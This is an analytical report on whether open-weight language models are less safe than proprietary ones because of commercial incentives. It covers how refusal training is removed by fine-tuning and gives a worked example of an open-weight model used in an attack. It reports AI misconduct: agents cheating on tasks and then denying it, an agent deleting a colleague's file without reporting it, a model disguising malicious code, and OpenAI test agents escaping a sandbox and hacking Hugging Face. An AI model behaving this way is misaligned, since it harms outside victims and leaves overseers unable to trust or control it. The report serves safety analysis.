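# Whether the risks of open-weight language models matter as much as those of proprietary models, given commercial incentives for safety

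## Open-weight models, proprietary models and the argument from incentives

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word fragment is likely to come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The developer runs huge amounts of text through the program and adjusts the weights when its predictions are wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the numbers that define a model's behaviour and as the product of a very resource-intensive process. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run or change the model without repeating that process.

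Developers of proprietary, or "closed", language models keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models put the weights on the internet for anyone to download. Whether governments should restrict such releases became a political question in 2026. In July, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, backed an open letter in favour of open weights, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities.

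A company that sells access to a model loses customers when the model does harm, so it has a reason to make the model safer. No company has quite the same incentive when a copy of an open-weight model runs on a stranger's computer. Some people conclude that the risks of open-weight models go largely unaddressed. That argument has several steps, and any of them could be wrong.

### What publication changes

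Someone who uses a proprietary model never receives the weights. They send requests to the company's servers through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which connects a customer's own software to the model. The company can check who is asking, run the request through a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds) and screen the answer before returning it. It can also keep records, look for suspicious patterns across many requests and close accounts. These are system-level safeguards, meaning protections outside the model that only whoever runs it can apply. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay about biosecurity, puts monitoring first among the safety advantages of a closed service.

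Refusal training changes a model's weights. Once the model gives useful answers, the developer trains it further on harmful requests and rewards replies that decline them. The weights then produce refusals without a separate filter, but further training can change them again. Fine-tuning means training a finished model on a smaller set of data, and people do it for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a model to a company's documents. With other data, the same procedure weakens or removes refusals. This can also happen by accident. Özcan and colleagues note that a well-meaning user may damage the safety training while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

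When a developer publishes a model's weights, the refusal training is included but the system-level safeguards are not. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Z.ai, a Chinese developer that can guard the service it hosts but not copies of the weights that others run. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers, for themselves or for customers, can add filters or do without. A proprietary developer that learns of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, can also fix the model for all its users at once, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

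An "open-weight" model comes with less than an "open-source" one, though many people use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, expects an open-source AI system to come with its code and enough detail about its training data for others to build something similar. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the detail about training data that the definition asks for. The missing data matters little for risk, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. Licences make little difference to risk either. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly forbade it.

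### The developers in late 2026

The strongest proprietary models come from Anthropic (the Claude series), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The leading open-weight models are Chinese: Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, most of the top models by popularity are Chinese, and developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen alone, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). The best-known European developer is Mistral, in France.

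American companies returned to open weights in the second half of 2026. In July Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model with open weights, while the chipmaker Nvidia was expanding its Nemotron family, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, and the start-up Reflection presented its first model, Beam. Without those two models, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one, according to Nathan Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). Amazon (2026) followed with Ergo on 1 December.

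These models are large. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time, yet Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises it for a desktop computer, Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio. Open-weight models are also close behind the leading proprietary ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available proprietary model on 3 December, and Ergo about six months behind.

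Most of these companies have commercial reasons to give weights away. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond the company's own machines. Nvidia is betting that customisable models will sell more chips. Amazon's customers told it they wanted to run models on their own hardware or adapt them with their own data. Some companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, also run their open-weight models as a service. But the makers of open-weight models mostly lack income that depends on how each downloaded copy behaves.

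### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument from incentives has five premises.

1. When a model does harm, the company that sells access to it bears some of the cost, in lost customers, legal claims or a damaged reputation.
2. The company therefore spends money on making the model safer.
3. That spending protects the service the company runs.
4. Nobody has the same motive to make a model safe when strangers run it.
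5. Open-weight models are capable enough, and enough people use them, to do serious harm.

Therefore the risks of open-weight models are relatively unaddressed.

Premise 1 holds most clearly for harm that customers notice. Someone who loses savings to a scammer may never have heard of the company whose model wrote the messages, and then the scam hurts the company only if a journalist or a court connects the two. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who caused it. Proprietary models can produce externalities too, so open-weight and proprietary models may differ here only in degree.

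The argument requires reading an unstated "only" into premise 3. If what a company learns while protecting its own service also improves the models that others publish, some of the benefit is not limited to that service. The service's own protection is also imperfect. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two proprietary models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

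Premise 4 refers to "the same motive", which is weaker than "any motive". A cloud company that rents out an open-weight model can lose its own customers, and a developer can expect bad press if its published model is involved in a disaster. The premise is most convincing for a private person running a model at home.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone. Governments, universities and charities work on safety too, and they could concentrate on the models that companies neglect. The argument needs the further claim that they have not done so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) gives this claim some support. It sets out sixteen open technical challenges and describes research on safety tools specific to open-weight models as limited.

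Each premise needs its own evidence. "What commercial incentives do for the safety of proprietary models" covers premises 1 and 2, which are about company behaviour. "Which safeguards survive the publication of weights" covers premise 3, and "Who pays when an open-weight model does harm" covers premise 4. For premise 5, "The capability gap and the risk that a release adds" covers capability, and "How open-weight models are used and misused" covers practice. The conclusion could still fail if developers can build lasting protection into the weights, or if public weights help defenders more than attackers. "Safeguards that an open-weight model can carry" and "Whether wide access helps defenders and outside researchers" cover those possibilities, and "How much the risks of each kind of model matter" assesses the conclusion.

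### Early statements

In 2023, when hobbyists and small firms were trying to build a downloadable equivalent of ChatGPT, Lambert published the essay *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* in Interconnects. He used a distinction drawn by researchers at Anthropic between helpfulness, or how closely an answer matches what the user wants, and harmlessness. Open models were climbing the public leaderboards, which measured helpfulness, but almost all work on harmlessness took place inside private institutions. The usual method was red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful or unexpected answers. Lambert thought that most companies did this "for entirely reputational reasons", to keep customers happy and avoid the sort of coverage that Meta had received for its model Galactica. He could not say "who is going to foot the bill" for a model already in public hands. The essay contains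 premises 1, 2 and 4 of the argument from incentives.

Lambert also described an incentive in the opposite direction. People who built open models had started deleting chatbot refusals from their training data. Some of the resulting "uncensored" models scored better than the originals on automatic tests of helpfulness, so developers who wanted a high leaderboard rank had a reason to remove safety training. He suggested adding measures of bias, fairness or alignment to the leaderboards, and thought Hugging Face might offer safety training as a service before a model went up on its site. One reader replied that anyone who disliked this would host their model elsewhere. That objection is fair for developers who want a model without safety training, but weaker for those who only lack money or know-how, whom Lambert mainly had in mind. His immediate concern was biased and hurtful output rather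 than weapons.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) focused on extreme harm and compared publishing a model with offering it through an API. They argued that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Users can then get round the built-in safeguards, and no method reliably stops them. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also fine-tune the model, unobserved, to give it dangerous abilities it lacked, so a safety test carried out before release may reveal little about its behaviour afterwards. The developer can release a corrected version later but cannot make users install it, and those with bad intentions have good reason to keep the faulty one.

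This gave premises 3 and 4 a mechanism. Premise 5 was still a forecast, because Seger and colleagues judged that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They expected some later models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough, since developers might not adopt them voluntarily. Their doubt about voluntary adoption is in some tension with premise 2, that companies pay for safety without being forced to.

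By late 2025, the argument had become a call to redirect safety research. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper told fellow safety researchers that open-weight models were probably the most important place to apply research on safeguards, and that the safety community might need to "step up". He pointed to about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards, which anyone could find by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated". The figure shows that removing safeguards is common, but not how many people use the modified models or for what.

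*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, comes closest to the wording of the argument's conclusion. It says that the risks and the policy actions needed to reduce them "remain largely unaddressed". The piece criticizes governments that promote open models without preparing for the consequences, and one can agree with that criticism without believing that the market has made proprietary models safe.

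### Three meanings of "matter as much"

Even if the conclusion is true, it does not follow that open-weight risks matter as much as proprietary ones, because "matter as much" can refer to at least three different questions. One is which kind of model causes more harm in total. Another is how much harm a release adds to what people would have done anyway with the tools already available, which researchers call marginal risk. A third is where a million dollars or a year of a researcher's time would prevent the most harm.

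The answers can point in different directions. Every number in the following table is invented, and harm is in arbitrary units per year.

| Invented figures | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that people do with the models | 100 | 60 |
| Part of it that they would have done anyway with other tools | 90 | 35 |
| Harm that the models add | 10 | 25 |
| Current yearly spending on safety | $20 million | $1 million |
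| Harm that the next $1 million prevents, if safeguards stay in place | 0.5 | 2 |
| The same, if hosts remove nine in ten of the open-weight safeguards | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In this example, the proprietary models cause more total harm than the open-weight models, 100 against 60, but less added harm. Most people who misuse the proprietary services would have managed with something else, so those services add only 100 − 90 = 10, while the open-weight models add 60 − 35 = 25.

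Where extra effort does more good depends on how many safeguards survive after the weights are released, which has nothing to do with incentives. The proprietary companies have already bought the cheap improvements, and their next million prevents 0.5 units of harm. Hardly anyone has spent anything on open-weight safety, so the next million there could prevent 2 units if the safeguards stay in place. If hosts remove them in nine cases out of ten, the benefit falls to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the money does more good at the proprietary companies. Open-weight safety is the better investment only if more than a quarter of the safeguards survive (0.5 ÷ 2). The argument from incentives bears mainly on the spending row. Neglect makes it more likely that cheap improvements remain, but doesn't guarantee that they will last once other people have the weights.

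A yearly table also doesn't show how harm changes over time. A company can withdraw a service, but downloaded weights stay in circulation, so the 25 units could recur year after year. But as newer tools appear, more of that harm would have happened without the old release, so the release adds less.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander accepts that criminals will use open-weight models for hacking and perhaps for terrorism, and he expects billions of dollars in damage. He still advises people worried about AI to spend their political capital elsewhere. He argues that governments react to disasters far more readily than they prepare for them, and that a small attack with an open-weight model will probably come before a devastating one and lead to a ban. He expects no such warning before a takeover by a superintelligent system, and he does not think the big companies know how to prevent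 one either. He concedes that his argument is weaker for biological attacks, because attempts are so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may try one during the short period when the models would make it only slightly worse.

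## What commercial incentives do for the safety of proprietary models

When a proprietary model causes harm, its seller can lose money in at least five ways: customers leave, victims sue, the company's reputation suffers, insurers raise their prices and regulators intervene.

### How harm costs the seller

Business customers are usually the first affected when a model fails. Many of them now use models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from tests by the security start-up Gray Swan. An agent told to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A customer could move to a rival over such a failure, which gives the seller good reason to prevent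 it, but only if the customer would discover it.

Customers want to protect their own data, money and working time, but they don't reliably care about harm to strangers, and some want fewer safeguards. The essay *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* mentions a dispute in which the US Secretary of War demanded that Anthropic remove safeguards, and Anthropic refused with a $200 million contract at stake. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, mhdempsey calls the bet that a focus on safety would matter to users, regulators and investors "an incorrect assumption". That seems too sweeping for failures like the deleted file, since businesses pay partly for reliability.

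People can sue over harm if they know which product was involved and can argue that it contributed. Several families have sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicides and mental health crises of young users. The company agreed to settle cases, and according to the same essay, it announced new safety features only after it was sued. OpenAI faces similar claims, including one from the family of Adam Raine, who died at 16. The family alleges that ChatGPT helped him explore suicide methods. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot and had broken the company's terms of use.

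Copyright holders also sue model developers, and Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) cite nearly 30 such lawsuits in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The law is less clear about agents. As The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* points out, it remains uncertain whether the developer, the business that deployed the agent or nobody is liable when an agent causes real harm. Until courts decide, a developer can hope that someone else will have to pay.

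Bad publicity can hurt a company even when no court would hold it liable for the harm. It can also drive away staff, who are scarce and can easily find work at a rival. But harm attracts publicity only when there is a story with a recognisable culprit, and a slow rise in fraud or loneliness doesn't provide one. The threat of bad publicity also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about harm. Strauss and colleagues argue that the people best placed to watch for harm from deployed models have economic and reputational reasons to play it down.

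Insurance mostly passes on the pressure from lawsuits. An insurer that expects to pay for a company's accidents can demand precautions or charge a careless company more. But a liability policy pays what the company legally owes, so it adds little incentive to prevent harms that never reach a court. If the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it charges both the same premium, and insurance may weaken the motive for care.

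Regulators can act before anyone sues, and they can act on behalf of people who were never customers. Regulation is the only incentive that could in principle cover every kind of harm. But regulators need a law that applies, evidence, and staff who understand the technology. A company that fears a rule can also spend money on lobbying as well as on safety.

### Harms that cost the seller little

People who don't buy a model have the least influence over the company that sells it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models hacked into outside organisations, Semafor reported. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, created false accounts to urge a human developer to accept it, and then passed it off as an innocent mistake. A technology company can investigate such an attack and complain publicly, but a volunteer who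 maintains a small piece of free software may never learn what happened.

Some possible disasters would cause more damage than any company could pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion × 0.001 = $1 billion a year. The company can lose at most everything it has, so its own expected loss is $100 billion × 0.001 = $100 million a year. A precaution that removed the danger would be worth $300 million a year to society, but it would cost the company more than it saved. The company won't learn to take the precaution from experience either, because it will probably see nothing go wrong for decades without it.

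Other failures please customers. A model that flatters people may keep them talking longer, and developers who train on users' ratings risk rewarding the flattery. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched on 1 December 2026, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a rate of 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (tricks that steer users against their own interest). There was evidently also demand for explicit romantic role-play with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues note that Meta widened its permissions for it even after the lawsuits against Character.AI.

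Grok, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, had paying users but harmed people who had no part in the sale. In late December 2025 it began producing, at users' request, sexualised images of real people who had not consented, including children. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* cites a count of 4.4 million images in nine days, 1.8 million of them sexualised depictions of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children.

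The first cases of users undressing women in photographs with Grok surfaced in May 2025, more than half a year before the scandal broke. When it did, xAI at first answered journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". After California's attorney general opened an investigation, the company responded by announcing technical measures and limiting image generation to paying subscribers, which made the feature a reason to subscribe. Critics called this restriction "monetizing nonconsensual deepfakes".

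Competition can widen any of these gaps. A company that holds back a model for more testing loses sales at once, while much of the benefit goes to other people and comes later, if it comes at all. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit committed to safety. By 2024 it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year, saying their work had lost priority. The same essay lists this history as a counter-argument to its own case for turning safety into a business.

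### Where safety spending settles

A simple economic model makes premise 2, that companies pay for safety because harm costs them money, more precise. Suppose a company can spend its next dollar on safety or on making its models more capable. The first dollars spent on safety bring a large commercial return because they prevent the embarrassing failures that are easiest to fix, but later dollars bring less. The company keeps spending on safety until another dollar spent there earns no more than a dollar spent on capability.

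Suppose the company spends s on safety, people outside it publish the same kind of work worth x, and the commercial benefit of the two together is B(s + x). If a dollar spent on capabilities earns r, the company stops spending on safety where B′(s + x) = r, with B′ standing for the benefit of one further dollar of safety work. This condition fixes the total s + x, so the company funds only what outsiders do not. If the total is $100 million and a charity contributes $20 million, the company spends $80 million on safety instead of $100 million. The total amount of safety work stays the same, and the company has $20 million more for capabilities. The total rises only if the charity spends more than $100 million.

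Charitable spending on safety displaces company spending when it funds work the company would have bought, such as training its models not to damage customers' files, but not when it addresses a danger that costs the company nothing. If no seller has a commercial reason to make downloaded copies of open-weight models safer, charitable money spent on this replaces nothing, whereas the same money put into improving a proprietary service may mostly replace what the company would have spent.

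In the model, safety effort also depends on awareness of risk. Visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more worried, so effort grows. More effort means fewer accidents, so people worry less and effort falls again. Safety work that prevents small, visible accidents could therefore reduce later effort. Effort settles at the level that seems adequate to the people watching, which may be too low for dangers that have shown no signs yet.

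Outside safety work would fully displace a company's own only if it were a close substitute, but outsiders often can't see how people use a model or what its developer has already tried. Companies also want to be better than their rivals. Since they can all use a published technique, a company that sells itself as the safe choice may keep spending to stay ahead. And some of the people who set budgets care about safety for its own sake.

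A second assumption is that the company knows what safety is worth to it, but outside research can change its estimate. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that evidence about the importance of different risks improves a developer's choices between them. An outside group that demonstrates a danger can raise the amount the company wants to spend on safety, whereas one that supplies a standard fix lets it spend less.

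Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, also argues that the developer may not spend all the money saved on capabilities. If each gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the one before, anything that makes the developer stronger leads it to spend more on safety. Part of the charity's $20 million would then return as additional safety work. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker than it first appears, because advances in capability leak from one company to another.

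More safety work may also fail to reduce risk. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a lab whose staff consider life without AI as bad as a catastrophe caused by AI. In that case, extra safety work does not change the chance of survival, because the lab uses it to justify building a more capable system.

A made-up example gives the same result. Let C be the capability the lab chooses and S the amount of safety work, and let the chance of disaster be C ÷ S. The lab earns C if there is no disaster and nothing otherwise, so it maximizes its expected earnings, C × (1 − C ÷ S), by choosing C = S ÷ 2. If S is 10, the lab chooses a capability of 5 and runs a 50% risk. If outsiders double S to 20, it chooses 10 and the risk is still 50%. But if nobody will pay for a capability above 5, the lab stays at 5, and doubling the safety work halves the risk to 25%.

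The model is a good reason to ask whether a company would have done a piece of work anyway. But it includes no figures on how much companies cut their budgets when outsiders help, so it is weak grounds for treating all such work as worthless.

### What company researchers study

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used one of OpenAI's models to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. By their counts, safety and reliability made up about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies are paying for safety research. Other researchers cite that research heavily.

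Company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, while work on bias faded. Only 4% of the corporate safety papers covered topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities like false statements and copied text. Strauss and colleagues attribute this narrow focus to commercial incentives, because a company gains little from publishing bad news about its own product.

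However, the figure for universities was 6%, and university researchers have no product to protect, so part of the gap must have another cause. One cause that Strauss and colleagues describe is access, since only the companies hold the records of how people use deployed models. They also note that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves. Their count misses this private research, so it is better evidence about what the public can learn than about what the companies know.

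### Different results under similar incentives

If commercial incentives determined how safe a model is, companies selling similar products should have similarly safe models. Gray Swan's tracker allows a rough check. Its reward-hacking test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores it or crossing a boundary it should respect. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeats each variant five times and averages the share of runs with cheating. The table combines rates from the tracker and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

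| Proprietary model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Among the 20 models tested, the worst rate is almost eighty times the best. The top seven models are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were near the bottom, as the argument from incentives would predict, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than all of them. Rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Google's incentives can hardly vary that much between models, so a model's age and price, its training method and the team's priorities must matter a great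 deal. A buyer therefore can't predict much about how a model will behave just from knowing that it is proprietary.

Commercial incentives should also discourage cheating, since it directly harms the customer who ordered the work. Cheating may point to worse problems, as Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But customers can't easily reward the better developer until outside testers publish comparable figures, because most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests. If buyers start to use rankings like Gray Swan's, the companies at the bottom should face more pressure.

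The low rates at the top depend on the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute gave five earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models tasks in which they had to find a hidden piece of text by hacking, within set limits. Over 475 runs each, the models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of cases, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, most would not admit to doing anything wrong. The newer models may be better, but difficult hacking tasks also give an agent incentives to break the rules that tidying a file store does not.

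### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and the other was a more capable prototype for internal research. OpenAI ran them as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, and disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began to reach the internet on 8 July and searched for material that would help them solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's site. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

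Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model from Z.ai for part of its investigation, announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and said on 21 July that its models were responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also got into accounts at other services, four in all. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. Its staff saw no sign of intent to destroy anything.

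OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in other training runs started leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and by 26 May some had got onto the internet against the rules. An internal team saw both. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test but advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the internal service had broken down, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and closed the gaps they knew of. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the new escape began the next day. OpenAI now concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

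OpenAI had better protection on its public service, and it concludes in its technical report that the system-level safeguards there would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Those safeguards were not running in the test. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to leave out the filters that block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do, but that doesn't explain why nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agents. The public service had these safeguards because customers use it and criminals try to abuse it, while no customer would have noticed a weakness in the research environment. The intrusion hit another company and did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data.

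### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. On 7 August it paused some work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the level at which its own rules require special precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August the company said it had halted reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the intrusion and Astra's test results as the reasons.

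Politicians were also applying pressure. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) connects the slowdown with Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. Customers seem to have applied much less. By 11 September, two months after OpenAI's models had broken into another company, Astra was on the market and they were using it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

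Despite the August measures, a research model again gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. The proposal is based on the "safety case" used in aviation and nuclear power, a structured argument backed by evidence. OpenAI calls the proposal an aspiration for now.

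Firmer rules followed on 18 November. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, the company can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

Both halts in training and the strictest rules came after a model had escaped. The slowdown over Astra is the best evidence that incentives can work before harm, since OpenAI acted on a test result before that model had hurt anyone. But it came 17 days after the company had publicly admitted the intrusion, and nobody can know whether the same result would have slowed the work in June. Incentives still had some effect before the harm, because the tests and the safeguards on the public service existed before July. The harm made OpenAI willing to accept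 more delay and expense to protect people who weren't its customers.

OpenAI doubts that a single company can keep this up. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. At the end of November the company proposed common limits that no developer should pass without showing adequate safeguards. It argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Shared limits would also benefit OpenAI because it had just lost time to its rivals. Even so, the proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers reward caution enough to make up for the lost ground.

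## Who pays when an open-weight model does harm

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the copies, but it usually still has something to sell. Premise 4 of the argument from incentives is that nobody has the same motive to make a model safe when strangers run it. Whether that is true depends on how the developer makes money, who else handles the model before it does harm, and what the law requires of each of them.

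### Why companies give weights away

When one product becomes cheaper, people buy more of whatever they need to use with it. A free model makes computing power more useful, so companies that sell computing power have good reason to give models away. Nvidia, which sells chips, publishes its own open-weight models and has defended open weights in Washington. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association with keeping such models out of the government's safety reviews. Alibaba rents out computers through its cloud business, and companies that build on its free Qwen models are likely customers.

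Z.ai sells access to its models. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it charged $18 to $168 a month for a coding subscription, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its API cost $1.40 per million word fragments of input and $4.40 per million of output. Publishing the weights lets other hosts undercut those prices, but it also brings Z.ai users it would struggle to reach by advertising. Chinese developers have gained many users this way. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

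Mistral sells models and support to businesses and governments that want to run AI on their own computers. These customers need their own filters, and Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size. Selling to these customers gives Mistral a commercial reason to make downloaded models safer, but only where the host wants a filter.

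Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could afford to publish its models because selling access to them was not its business. He also said Meta did not want to depend on a rival's technology. The first reason has since weakened because Meta now has a service of its own to protect. It has offered Muse Spark 1.1, a proprietary model, through an API since July 2026.

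Governments also encourage developers to publish model weights. Xi Jinping has backed open weights, and in the United States Just Security has argued that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and smaller governments around the world towards Chinese models. A developer that relies on political support has reason to avoid a scandal but also to publish early.

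These companies all gain from having more users, who may prefer a model with fewer refusals. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user called GLM-5.3 "fantastic" but complained that it declined too many requests. A developer could still lose a lot if a disaster led governments to restrict all open-weight models. But every developer would share that loss, and one company's precautions can't prevent a disaster involving a careless competitor's model. So each company has less reason to take precautions than the industry as a whole does.

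### One break-in, from developer to victim

Suppose a developer publishes a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A small security firm fine-tunes it for testing its clients' systems, removes its refusals because they interfere with that work, and posts the result online. A hosting company rents out the modified model, and one of its customers uses it to break into a dental clinic's computers. The customer locks the patient files and demands a ransom, and the clinic loses $400,000.

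| | What they could have done | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model's hacking ability, train it to refuse, delay or withhold the weights | Some reputation, if anyone identifies the model |
| Security firm | Keep the refusals, or give the modified model only to its own staff | Very little |
| Host | Check customers, filter requests, keep records, close accounts | One customer's fees, and perhaps a lawsuit |
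| User | Not attack the clinic | Their freedom, if the police find them |
| Clinic | Update its software, keep separate backups | $400,000 |

The host knows most about the attack while it is happening, but it has little financial reason to look. Suppose it has 10,000 customers who each pay $20 a month, and identity checks would drive away 5% of them. The checks would cost it 500 × $20 × 12 = $120,000 a year in revenue. Preventing one such break-in a year would save the public $400,000. The host gains from the checks only if it expects to pay more than 30% of the damage (120,000 ÷ 400,000). A large cloud company with a reputation to lose may expect that, but a small one that accepts anonymous payment probably doesn't.

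With a proprietary model, one company usually develops and hosts the model and controls what customers may fine-tune. It has the technical knowledge, the records and enough money to be worth suing. The clinic may still get nothing from it, and the victims of Grok's image generator found that harm to outsiders can go on for months. But a court or a journalist at least knows where to start. Open weights divide the same powers among companies that may never have dealt with one another, and each can blame another.

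If the attacker ran the model on their own computer, only the developer and the security firm could have intervened, and either would have had to act before anyone knew about the clinic.

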